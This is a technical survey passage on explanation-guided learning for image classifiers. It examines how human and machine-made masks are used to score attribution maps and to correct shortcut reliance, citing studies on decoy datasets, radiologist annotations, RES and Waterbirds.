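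Mohseni and colleagues compared their graded masks with ordinary object outlines by scoring Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs against each. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896. They also asked 200 people to rate how well such maps explained the label. These ratings had a correlation of 0.428 with scores from the graded masks and 0.268 with scores from the outlines. The graded masks therefore predicted people's ratings better, but this is a test of plausibility, and Mohseni and colleagues say that their benchmark does not measure faithfulness. The raters were also harder on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that highlighted the background, a bias that matters for finding shortcuts.

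Eye tracking records where people look without asking them to draw. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, had 20 people look freely at 160 pictures and then look at them again while typing an explanation of each label. Gaze was more focused during the explanations, so the same person's gaze map of a picture changes with the task.

In the main study 62 people wrote explanations; 47 of them looked at many features of an object and 15 concentrated on a few. People with the wider gaze tended to write explanations that two data scientists rated higher (a correlation of 0.48 after adjusting for the writers' English). Yang and colleagues therefore used only the wider-looking group's gaze as their human standard. This is defensible if the aim is to imitate good explainers, but writing a full explanation requires looking at more features than recognising the object does, so the standard puts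 a model that needs only a few at a disadvantage.

They then trained a network to predict these gaze maps, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with real gaze maps for unseen pictures. They used the predictions to rank three explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, so the "human" standard in that ranking is a network's estimate of where one kind of viewer would have looked.

### Radiologists on the same X-rays

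Experts also disagree about which pixels are relevant. For the chest X-ray benchmark that Baniecki and colleagues criticised, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 X-rays, and their outlines became the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the findings in the same X-rays, following the same instructions. They knew which findings were present, so they only had to decide where each one was.

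Even for an enlarged heart, the finding with the highest agreement, the average IoU between the second group and the reference was 0.72. The second group also marked the single most representative point for each finding. This point fell inside the reference outline more than 90% of the time for four of the ten findings: an enlarged heart, a widened central chest, air around the lung, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. The radiologists mostly agreed on where these four findings were, even when their borders differed.

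These figures affect how attribution map scores should be read. Across the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU with the reference was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 128% higher than the radiologists'. The likely reason is that the two groups had different ideas of how far the finding extends, and the map happened to be closer to the reference. A coarse heatmap is unlikely to locate consolidation better than a radiologist does, and Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

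The researchers point out that radiologists use discretion when they draw borders, and that their training differs between institutions and countries. The second group also had less experience, 9 to 18 years compared with 18 to 27, so the study can't separate expertise from training or from ordinary variation. Some evidence is also hard to outline. For example, radiologists recognise air around the lung partly because the normal lung pattern is missing near the edge of the chest.

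### How combining masks changes a score

Suppose Ann marks 15 pixels of a picture and Ben marks 25, and they share 12. Together they marked 15 + 25 − 12 = 28 pixels, so their IoU is 12/28, or about 0.43. A model whose map matches Ann's mask perfectly scores 1 against her and 0.43 against Ben, an average of 0.71. No other region has a higher average, so 0.71 is the best possible score here, although it would look mediocre in a table.

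Researchers usually combine the masks first and report one score. To see what this does, add a third person, Cleo, who marks the 12 shared pixels and 6 more that only Ben had marked. There are four common ways to combine the three masks:

- The intersection keeps the 12 pixels that everyone marked.
- The majority mask keeps the 18 pixels that at least two people marked.
- The union keeps all 28 pixels that anyone marked.
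- The soft average gives each pixel the fraction of people who marked it.

The soft average needs a version of IoU for graded values. With map value *a* and mask value *m* at each pixel *p*, a common one is

$$\text{soft IoU}=\frac{\sum_p \min(a_p,m_p)}{\sum_p \max(a_p,m_p)}$$

The next table scores three models whose maps are faithful and have the value 1 on every pixel the model uses and 0 elsewhere.

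| The model relies on | Intersection | Majority | Soft average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's 15 pixels | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Ben's 25 pixels | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| the 12 shared pixels | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

If models are scored against the intersection of the annotators' marks, the model with the shared pixels ranks first and the model with Ben's pixels ranks last. Using the union reverses the whole order. A comparison of the same models therefore depends partly on how the annotators' marks are combined.

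The rule for combining annotators' marks matters even more in training, because the intersection may leave out real evidence and the union may include a shortcut that one careless person marked.

### Learning from several annotators

A training method can compare the map with each annotator's mask instead of combining the masks beforehand. *MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes two simple ways to do this. One averages the loss over all annotators, and the other uses only the mask with the smallest loss.

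Averaging can amount to a majority vote. Take a pixel that *k* of *n* people marked, and let *a* be the map's value there, between 0 and 1. With the *L*₁ distance, the average loss at this pixel is

$$\frac{k}{n}(1-a)+\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)a=\frac{k}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{2k}{n}\Big)a$$

The loss is lowest at *a* = 1 if more than half of the people marked the pixel, and at *a* = 0 if fewer than half did. It therefore treats evidence as irrelevant when only a minority noticed it. With squared distance, the loss is lowest at the soft average, *a* = *k*/*n*, where *k* of the *n* people marked the pixel.

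Using only the smallest loss has a different weakness, because it selects the annotator whose mask already fits the model best. If a model relies on a ruler beside a mole and one of three doctors drew a box that includes the ruler, the smallest loss may come from that box, leaving the model's reliance on the ruler uncorrected.

Zhang and colleagues designed MAGI for medical scans, where one annotator may outline a lung nodule more generously than another. Two practical problems make this harder: some annotators skip some scans, and the data often don't record who drew which mask. MAGI deals with them in four steps, which it trains together:

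1. It combines the available masks into a provisional mask, which stands in for the unknown correct one.
2. A network receives the scan, the provisional mask and a list of numbers that represents one annotator's habits. From these it predicts the mask that this annotator would draw.
3. An algorithm pairs each real mask with the most similar predicted mask, using each prediction at most once. This estimates who drew what.
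4. The correction loss compares the model's attribution map with the predicted masks and gives each annotator a learned weight.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method predicts better than earlier correction methods on two medical datasets. If annotators have stable habits, the method can learn, for example, that one person always draws too wide. It helps less with errors the annotators share, because the provisional mask comes from the same people and omits any evidence they all overlooked.

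Human masks are also expensive, which is Hong and colleagues' objection to methods such as MAGI, and asking several people to mark every picture multiplies the expense. *MEGL* (2024) uses written explanations to guide the maps, and for pictures without masks it trains the maps to have the same overall distribution as the masks in the rest of the dataset. This helps with missing masks more than with conflicting ones, and a map could fit the overall distribution while highlighting the wrong part of a particular picture.

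### Developers steering a network

In the studies described so far, the people marking pictures did not see how their marks affected a model. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 12 developers use a tool called DeepFuse over two days to correct a network that classified people in COCO photographs as men or women. The researchers had planted a shortcut by adding a green star to the corner of 167 training pictures of men. In the validation and test sets, the star appeared only on pictures of women.

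DeepFuse sorts the validation pictures by the objects that their attribution maps highlight. The developer decides which maps are unreasonable. The tool uses an object detector to suggest an outline of the person, which the developer accepts or redraws. The network then trains further with RES, a loss that allows for imperfect masks. Sun and colleagues compared the resulting network with the original and with one trained further without marks.

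| Network | Test accuracy | IoU with the person | Maps judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Further training without marks | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Further training with marks (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

Training without any marks produced 31.4 of the roughly 35 points of improvement in accuracy, and the marks added about 4. All 12 corrected networks beat the network trained without marks, which is encouraging, but there was only one network to compare them with. The significance test counts that network's result 12 times, so it ignores how much the result would vary if the ordinary training were repeated. The 12 sets of masks are also not independent, because the same detector suggested the outlines.

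The test is also weak because the pictures that the developers marked, like the test pictures, had stars only on women. If the further training also used these pictures' labels, a network could improve by learning that the star now means "woman". Test pictures with stars on both sexes would show whether it had stopped using the star.

Six of the 12 developers said that adjusting the maps could be subjective, even though a person in a photograph is about as clear a target as annotators get. Sun and colleagues propose firmer guidelines with consistent criteria. DeepFuse offers three definitions of a reasonable map: the highlighted area may contain only relevant objects, mostly relevant objects, or any relevant object at all. Guidelines would make people more consistent, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as relevant. For example, the researchers say that neckties can be mere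 context for this task, but a mask of the whole person would normally include the tie.

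## Experiments with planted shortcuts, where the correct mask is known

Researchers can avoid disagreement over masks by adding the shortcut to the pictures on purpose. They then know exactly which pixels contain it, so the irrelevance mask is correct by construction. They can also break the link between shortcut and label in the test pictures, measure how much accuracy a correction recovers, and check the mask scores against that result.

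### The decoy datasets

In Decoy MNIST, a dataset by Ross and colleagues, each picture has a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner. The square's shade indicates the digit only in training, where it is 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a zero gets a white square and a nine a dark grey one. The square covers only 16 of 784 pixels, but its shade alone is enough to label every training picture correctly.

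*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) used the same recipe on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of ten kinds of clothing. It corrected the model with counterexamples, adding one, three or five copies of each training picture with random values in the square.

The square misleads some networks more than others. Ghitu and colleagues report a test accuracy of 63.9% for their uncorrected network, averaged over groups of pictures, compared with 55% for that of Ross and colleagues. In Ghitu and colleagues' network, the Ross loss raised accuracy to 92.2%, and the best of their own methods raised it to 97.0%. So even with perfect masks, the Ross loss fell at least 4.8 points short of what that network could reach. In the group where the network did worst, accuracy was 22.4% without correction, 85.4% with the Ross loss and 94.7% with the best method.

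### Six corrections compared

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on both decoy datasets, using a small convolutional network and a correct mask for every training picture. Five of the methods change the loss, and one changes the data:

- The Ross loss penalises input gradients inside the square.
- RRR-G is the same penalty applied to Grad-CAM maps.
- RBR multiplies the gradients by influence functions, which estimate how strongly a change to a training picture would change the model.
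- CDEP, which Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interpretations are Useful*, splits the network's output into the part due to a chosen region and the rest, and penalises the region's part.
- HINT rewards the model for matching its Grad-CAM map to a relevance mask of the whole digit or garment.
- Counterexamples are copies of the training pictures with random values in the square.

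The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column is for ISIC19, a version of the ISIC skin photographs.

| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Uncorrected | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Ross loss | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
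| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

On the digits, every method recovers most of the lost accuracy. The Ross loss recovers all of it on both datasets, which is strong evidence that a penalty on the right pixels can change what a model relies on. HINT doesn't improve accuracy on the clothing pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding attention to the garment isn't enough to stop the network from relying on the square.

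Networks corrected with RRR-G or CDEP have intermediate test accuracy on clothing. This is hard to interpret because their accuracy on the training pictures also fell, to about 90%, compared with 99.5% for the uncorrected network. They may still use the square, or they may ignore it but have learned the clothes less well.

These are also close to best-case results. Friedrich and colleagues tried correction strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. Someone dealing with a real shortcut usually has no shortcut-free pictures to tune on. The best strength also varied a lot. For HINT, it was 1,000 on the digits and 0.1 on the clothing.

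### Overfitting to the explainer

The wrong-reason score of Friedrich and colleagues sets negative map values to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. It then counts the marked pixels whose value exceeds a threshold α, which is the average pixel value over all the test maps:

$$\text{WR}=\frac{\text{number of marked pixels with value above }\alpha}{\text{number of marked pixels}}$$

If 4 of the square's 16 pixels are above the threshold, the score is 25%. A model that ignores the square can still score above zero, because its map may have some above-average pixels there.

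Friedrich and colleagues computed the score with three explanation methods. LIME, the third, hides parts of a picture, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. None of the losses used it in training. These are the scores for the decoy digits:

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Ross loss | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
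| RRR-G | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| HINT | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

The Ross loss penalises input gradients and reduces their score to zero. RRR-G penalises Grad-CAM maps and does best on those maps. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer used in training. The other explainers' scores usually fall too, though by less, so the correction isn't limited to one kind of map.

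They state that the scores fall for all methods on all datasets, but 5 of their 54 corrected scores are higher than the uncorrected ones. For example, HINT's Grad-CAM score on the digits rises from 38.7% to 46.8% while accuracy rises by almost 18 points. On the clothing pictures, HINT's Grad-CAM score falls from 34.8% to 27.8% and accuracy doesn't change. HINT trains on Grad-CAM maps, so a score can move in the wrong direction even when it comes from the explainer the method was trained with.

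An explainer that played no part in training may be a better guide. On the clothing pictures, LIME is the only one of the three explainers whose scores rank the six methods in the same order as their accuracy. The match is only suggestive, because there are just six methods and it doesn't hold on the digits, where all six accuracies lie within 2.5 points of each other. LIME's scores are also hard to take literally, because it still highlights about a third of the square after the Ross loss has fully restored accuracy.

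### Lower scores without higher accuracy on ISIC19

ISIC19 has no planted shortcut, but it has a known one, the coloured patch that appears beside many harmless skin lesions. Friedrich and colleagues removed the pictures with patches from their main test set. None of the six methods raised accuracy above the uncorrected model's 88.4%, but many wrong-reason scores fell. With RRR-G, the Grad-CAM score fell from 35.2% to 0.9%.

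Friedrich and colleagues interpret this as a real improvement that accuracy doesn't reflect. They point out that accuracy is a good measure only if the test pictures contain no other shortcuts, and these pictures may contain some. After training with the Ross loss, an attribution map highlighted the dark corners of a photograph, which could be another shortcut. A model that switched from relying on the patch to relying on the corners would have stopped using one shortcut without becoming more accurate.

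Another possible explanation is that the score merely reflects the training target, since training lowered the map's values inside the patches and the score counts high values there. The same paper's supplement gives relevant results from two test sets with the same cancerous pictures. The harmless pictures have patches in one set and none in the other.

| Training | Accuracy with patches | Accuracy without patches | Gap |
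|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 93.0% | 88.4% | 4.6 |
| Ross loss | 94.2% | 88.1% | 6.1 |
| RRR-G | 92.3% | 88.4% | 3.9 |

If a correction stopped the model from using patches, the gap should shrink. It grows with the Ross loss and shrinks by only 0.7 points with RRR-G, even though the Grad-CAM score falls almost to zero. Friedrich and colleagues conclude from the gap that the models still use the patches to some extent. These results favour the rival reading but don't prove it, because the pictures with patches may also be easier to classify for reasons unrelated to the patch. Pasting patches onto photographs of cancers would test more directly whether the models use them.

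Accuracy is also a crude measure here. In the version of the collection that Rieger and colleagues used, 19,372 pictures were harmless and 2,282 cancerous, and about half of the harmless ones had patches. If the proportions in ISIC19 are similar, a model that calls every patch-free picture harmless would be right about 81% of the time, slightly more often than the network corrected with RBR.

Rieger and colleagues used measures that are less sensitive to this imbalance. On pictures without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.56 to 0.61. So accuracy may miss a small benefit. But leaving the pictures with patches out of training, with no correction, already gave 0.88 and 0.59. The Ross loss gave much lower scores, 0.75 and 0.46, though memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues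 to use small batches and limited their search for good settings.

### Half masks and wrong masks

Friedrich and colleagues also tested incorrect masks. A correct mask covers the whole square or, for HINT, the whole digit or garment. An incomplete mask covers half of that region (the top half according to the main text, the lower half according to the supplement). An arbitrary mask is a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from both the square and the digit. For counterexamples, the mask determines which pixels get random values.

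This table gives the change in test accuracy, in points, compared with the uncorrected network:

| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: incomplete | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross loss | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
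| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

On the digits, the Ross loss does nearly as well with incomplete masks as with correct ones, but on the clothing pictures it loses about 7 points of its 31-point gain. RRR-G loses roughly half of its gain on the digits, and counterexamples keep only 3.4 of their 29.4 points on the clothing. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that incomplete masks do nearly as well as correct ones for all methods, which they think suggests that correction would still work despite human error.

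The researchers acknowledge the exception for counterexamples. They explain that the copies still contain half of the square, in the same shade as the whole, and that the original pictures stay in the training data, so the model can still learn the shortcut.

The Ross loss probably does so much better partly because of the size of the network's filters. Each covers 5 by 5 pixels, so a filter that responds to the unmarked half of a 4-by-4 square usually overlaps the marked half too, and the penalty on the marked half weakens the response to both. If so, the result may not carry over to a shortcut whose parts lie far apart, such as a watermark with text in two corners.

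HINT's results on clothing are stranger, because a mask of the whole garment changes nothing while a mask of half the garment adds 21 points. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and garments fill much of the picture, so a full mask may also reward cells that respond to the square. Whatever the reason, the more complete relevance mask gave a much worse model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement with the full mask measures how good a model's reasons are.

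The arbitrary masks are a control. They contain no useful information, so they shouldn't change accuracy. But CDEP gains 17.8 points from them on the digits, nearly as much as from correct masks. Without this control, CDEP's gain from correct masks would have seemed to come from the annotator's knowledge of where the square is. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP probably fails the sanity check.

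With empty masks, which mark nothing, CDEP gained 3.5 points on the digits and 6.0 on the clothing, but the results varied so much between runs that the true effect may be zero. Most of CDEP's gain from arbitrary masks therefore seems to come from penalising some region, no matter which. This fits a remark by Ross and colleagues that making a model less sensitive to all its pixels can by itself improve generalisation. Researchers have used random regions as a similar control in visual question answering.

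RRR-G also gained 7.9 points from arbitrary masks on the clothing pictures, more than a third of its gain from correct ones. RBR's accuracy on clothing instead fell by 37.3 points, to about 21%, and Friedrich and colleagues think the arbitrary masks made its training collapse.

A small number of masks can stop a network from relying on a planted square. The Ross loss needed only a few dozen, while counterexamples needed many more. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put a square in all four corners of every digit picture and used masks for 189 of 54,000 training pictures, which brought accuracy to within 1.7% of its level on clean digits. Friedrich and colleagues also switched on the correction after 50 rounds of ordinary training, when the network already relied on the square. All the methods except CDEP and RBR could still recover the lost accuracy.

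### Correcting several explainers at once

If a model overfits to one explainer, an obvious remedy is to train on several. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, added the penalties of different methods together. (XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning, their name for the correction loop.) They also computed scores with integrated gradients, which add up a model's gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. These are their results for the decoy digits:

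| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross loss | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 98.8% |
| Ross loss and RRR-G | 0.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 29.6% | 98.1% |
| Ross loss, RRR-G and RBR | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 27.9% | 98.3% |
| Ross loss and HINT | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 27.4% | 94.4% |

Combining penalties mostly lowers the scores of the explainers used in training, while LIME's score falls by only a few points. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting conclude that combined methods improve explanation quality while accuracy stays about the same. They warn that the score of an explainer used in training is not a suitable indicator of whether a model still uses the shortcut.

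The digit experiment provides little evidence about whether better maps reflect better reasons, because the Ross loss alone already reaches the accuracy of a network trained without squares. In the last row, adding HINT to the Ross loss improves the maps, as measured by lower Grad-CAM and LIME scores, but reduces accuracy by more than four points. This is a reason to doubt that better maps reflect better reasons, since somebody who had only the maps would pick the worse classifier.

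### Backgrounds and colour casts

Dembinsky and colleagues planted larger shortcuts. They pasted Fashion-MNIST garments onto photographs and made one of three cues predict the garment: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. The mask was the exact outline of the garment, so it was a relevance mask.

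Two of their losses act on the attribution map. One penalises attribution outside the garment, and the other rewards a map that resembles the mask. These losses raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but they raised accuracy on pictures with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Another method, which used the same masks to make extra training pictures showing only the garment, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. Ranking the methods by mask agreement would therefore not put the most effective correction first.

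The improvement in the maps also depended on the explainer. Training used plain gradients, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but less well to LIME and two other methods that change or hide parts of the picture. Friedrich and colleagues found the same overfitting in a different network with different shortcuts.

These accuracy gains were much smaller than the 20 or 30 points on the decoy datasets because the shortcuts were less reliable and the masks outlined the garment instead of the cue. The form of the loss may matter too. Dembinsky and colleagues rescale each map to a fixed total, so their penalty depends on the *share* of attribution outside the garment. Suppose the garment and the corner square each have a total gradient of 1, so that half of the attribution is on the square. If training raises the garment's gradient to 9, the square's share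 drops to 10%, but changing the square still affects the output as much as before. The original Ross penalty can't be lowered this way because it depends on the size of the gradient at the marked pixels.

Colour casts were the hardest shortcuts to correct. Showing only the garment removes a corner square completely and most of a background, but it leaves any colour cast on the garment.

### How planted shortcuts differ from real ones

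The decoy square is an unusually easy target. It is small and lies in a corner, so an annotator can mark all of it without marking much of the digit. It also looks much the same in every picture, which is probably why a few dozen masks are enough. The experiments with colour casts show how much these results depend on the square being separate from the digit.

A program also drew the masks in these experiments from the known position of the square, so no person had to look at a map, notice something odd and decide what to mark. Even the faulty masks in the feedback test are simulated, and people make other mistakes, such as leaving out a kind of evidence they have never thought of. The experiments therefore show that correction can work when the marks are right, but not how often a user's marks would be right.

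Each picture also has only one planted shortcut. Ghitu and colleagues warn that when there are several, suppressing some can make a model rely more on the others. In a decoy dataset, once the square is gone, the model can rely only on the digit. In a skin photograph, a model that stops relying on the patch may turn to the dark corners, and a wrong-reason score based on the patch mask would not reflect that change.

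## Experiments with incomplete, coarse and machine-made masks

On ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels hold the evidence, so there is no perfect reference mask. Researchers can still test how mask quality affects a model by making masks worse on purpose or taking them from a source that requires less work. Some of these experiments measure mask agreement and others measure accuracy, and one often improves without the other.

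### Four losses and one bounding box

Rao and colleagues trained networks to name the objects in PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs, using bounding boxes as relevance masks. If a picture showed several objects of one class, the mask combined all their boxes. Let *M* be 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, let *a* be the attribution at a pixel divided by the largest value in the map, and let *N* be the number of pixels in the picture. A plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The four losses are then:

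$$\begin{aligned}
L_1:&\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_p\left|M_p-a_p^+\right|\\
\text{cross-entropy}:&\quad -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_p M_p\log a_p^+\\
\text{extended Ross penalty}:&\quad \sum_p(1-M_p)\,a_p^2\\
\text{energy}:&\quad -\frac{\sum_p M_p\,a_p^+}{\sum_p a_p^+}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a picture has 100 pixels and a box around a boat covers 40 of them, 24 showing the boat and 16 showing water. The table gives the losses for three possible maps.

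| Attribution map | *L*₁ | Cross-entropy | Ross penalty | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the boat, 0.1 on the water in the box, 0 elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 on the whole box, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 on the whole picture | 0.6 | 0 | 60 | −0.4 |

The *L*₁ and cross-entropy losses are both lower for the second map than for the first, so they push attribution from the boat onto the water beside it. Cross-entropy is also zero for the third map, because it doesn't count anything outside the box. The energy loss and the Ross penalty are the same for the first two maps, so the classification loss determines which pixels inside the box receive attribution, and it favours those that help to predict the label.

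Rao and colleagues checked this on VOC test pictures that also had exact object outlines, measuring how much of the attribution inside the box fell on the object itself. The energy loss did better than the *L*₁ loss for every type of network and at both layers they tested.

The energy loss and the extended Ross penalty use relative attribution, so a model can lower them just by raising its attribution inside the box. The same is true of Dembinsky and colleagues' penalty.

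### Few boxes and oversized boxes

Boxes on just 25 pictures, 1% of the VOC training set, changed the maps a lot. The next table shows mask agreement separately from F1, which here measures how well the network identifies the objects. The X-DNN is a type of network whose integrated gradients are quick to compute. All figures are percentage-point changes from the unguided network.

| Experiment | Change in mask agreement | Change in F1 |
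|---|---|---|
| Boxes on 1% of pictures, largest energy gain | +23.0 energy score | −0.3 |
| Boxes on 1% of pictures, largest IoU gain | +1.4 IoU | −2.5 |
| Boxes on all pictures, one X-DNN | +7.2 energy score | +1.4 |
| Boxes on all pictures, another X-DNN | +11.9 IoU | +1.4 |

These are some of the best results from a large search. Rao and colleagues trained each configuration at three correction strengths, saved the model after every round of training, and kept every model that no other model beat on F1, energy score and IoU together. Across all configurations, they found that better mask agreement usually came with a lower F1. They attribute this to the test pictures resembling the training pictures, so that context such as water still helps to identify a boat, while guidance reduces the network's use of it.

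Mask agreement was about as good with boxes on 10% of the pictures as with boxes on all of them. Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough to counter shortcuts, and that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number.

Rao and colleagues also enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, but scored the models against the original boxes. A 50% enlargement more than doubles a box's area if it applies to both width and height. Scores barely changed with the energy loss and got steadily worse with the *L*₁ loss. This follows from the formulas, because with a bigger box, attribution must cover a bigger area under the *L*₁ loss but is only allowed there under the energy loss.

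They conclude that the energy loss is highly robust to annotation errors, but they tested only enlarged boxes, which still contain the whole object. A box that is too small would make the energy loss penalise real evidence.

### Birds on the wrong background

In Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, every landbird in the training set is on land and every waterbird is on water. In the test set, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. The dataset therefore tests a model's accuracy when the background is a known shortcut in training.

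Rao and colleagues used box annotations for a random 1% of the training pictures. They chose among saved models using validation pictures that had the same shortcut as the training pictures. This is more realistic than the method of Friedrich and colleagues, who tuned on test accuracy.

The table shows test accuracy for two networks, a B-cos network and a standard ResNet-50. The B-cos network is designed so that its attribution map exactly describes how each pixel contributes to the output. Guidance can act on a map of the input pixels or on a coarser map from the network's final layer.

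| Network and guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, energy, input | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos, *L*₁, input | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| ResNet, none | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| ResNet, energy, input | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| ResNet, energy, final layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |
| ResNet, *L*₁, final layer | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |

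The paper's main result is a rise in accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1% for waterbirds on land, which it calls the worst group. But the B-cos network does even worse on landbirds on water, where the energy loss raises accuracy by only 3.2 points and *L*₁ doesn't raise it at all. The guided B-cos networks classify more than 99% of landbirds on land correctly, so they still rely on the background.

The ResNet guided at its final layer improved much more, by about 7 points overall. The two losses gave nearly the same accuracy there, even though the *L*₁ loss rewards attribution to the background inside the box, and the background is the shortcut in this dataset. The energy loss produced better maps but no clear advantage in accuracy.

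The final layer's success is a little surprising. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replaced a network's internal values at the location of a cue, such as the background, with values from a copy of the picture without the cue. This largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but not in later ones, because the information had by then spread to other locations. A final-layer map can therefore highlight only the bird and still reflect the background. The accuracy gains suggest that guidance at this layer does reduce reliance on the background, but the map alone can't show by how much.

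Overall accuracy was lower with guidance than without it in 5 of the 24 cases that Rao and colleagues tested. The cases covered three kinds of network, two layers and two losses, with each combination trained to identify either the bird or the background.

### A loss for imperfect human masks

The boxes in these experiments came from existing datasets. Other problems appear when people draw the evidence themselves, and *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces a loss designed for three of them. People draw inaccurate edges. They stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so they leave out other evidence. Their marks are also binary, while an attribution map has continuous values. The developers using DeepFuse trained with the *RES* loss.

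RES accepts both positive marks *F*, for pixels that should matter, and negative marks *C*, for pixels that should not. Let *K* be 1 at every pixel with either kind of mark and 0 at the rest, and let *A* be the attribution map. For one picture the loss is

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \big\|\big[\hat A-(F-C)\big]\cdot K\big\|-\alpha\Big\}\;+\;d\big(A\cdot K,\ h(F,C)\cdot K\big)$$

The first term accounts for the difference between on-off marks and continuous values. It uses a threshold to convert the map into a map *Â* of 1s and −1s. An algorithm chooses the threshold that puts as many marked pixels as possible on the correct side. The tolerance *α* allows a small amount of disagreement. Because a hard threshold has no useful gradient, a smooth curve replaces it during training.

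The second term measures the distance *d* between the continuous map and a softened version of the marks, *h*(*F*, *C*). RES-G softens them with a fixed blur, and RES-L learns the blur during training. The blur is meant to handle inaccurate edges by replacing the sharp jump at the edge with intermediate values. But multiplying by *K* discards the blurred values that fall outside the marks, so the blur softens the target only at marked pixels.

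*K* also handles missing regions. Gao and colleagues give the example of a picture in which an annotator outlined several wildflowers as evidence for "wild nature" but missed one. The *L*₁ loss would penalise attribution on the missed flower, whereas RES ignores it. But RES also ignores attribution on an unmarked watermark. If a picture has only positive marks, this loss does not discourage the model from using a shortcut outside them.

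Gao and colleagues tested RES on two tasks, distinguishing pictures of men from pictures of women in COCO, and natural scenes from urban ones. For each task they trained a ResNet-50 on 100 marked pictures and tested it on 750. They compared RES with GRADIA, which uses the *L*₁ loss, and HAICS, which uses cross-entropy on both kinds of mark. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Men/women: accuracy | Men/women: IoU | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: IoU |
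|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 68.4% | 13.7% | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| GRADIA | 70.0% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 39.6% |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RES-G | 71.3% | 23.0% | 95.9% | 46.0% |
| RES-L | 70.4% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 44.6% |

RES-G is 2 to 3 points more accurate than training without masks. But GRADIA, which treats the masks as perfect, achieves most of that gain on the scenes and about half of it on the other task. Handling imperfect masks adds roughly one point of accuracy. IoU improves much more, but the test masks come from the same drawing tool as the training masks, so they probably have the same faults.

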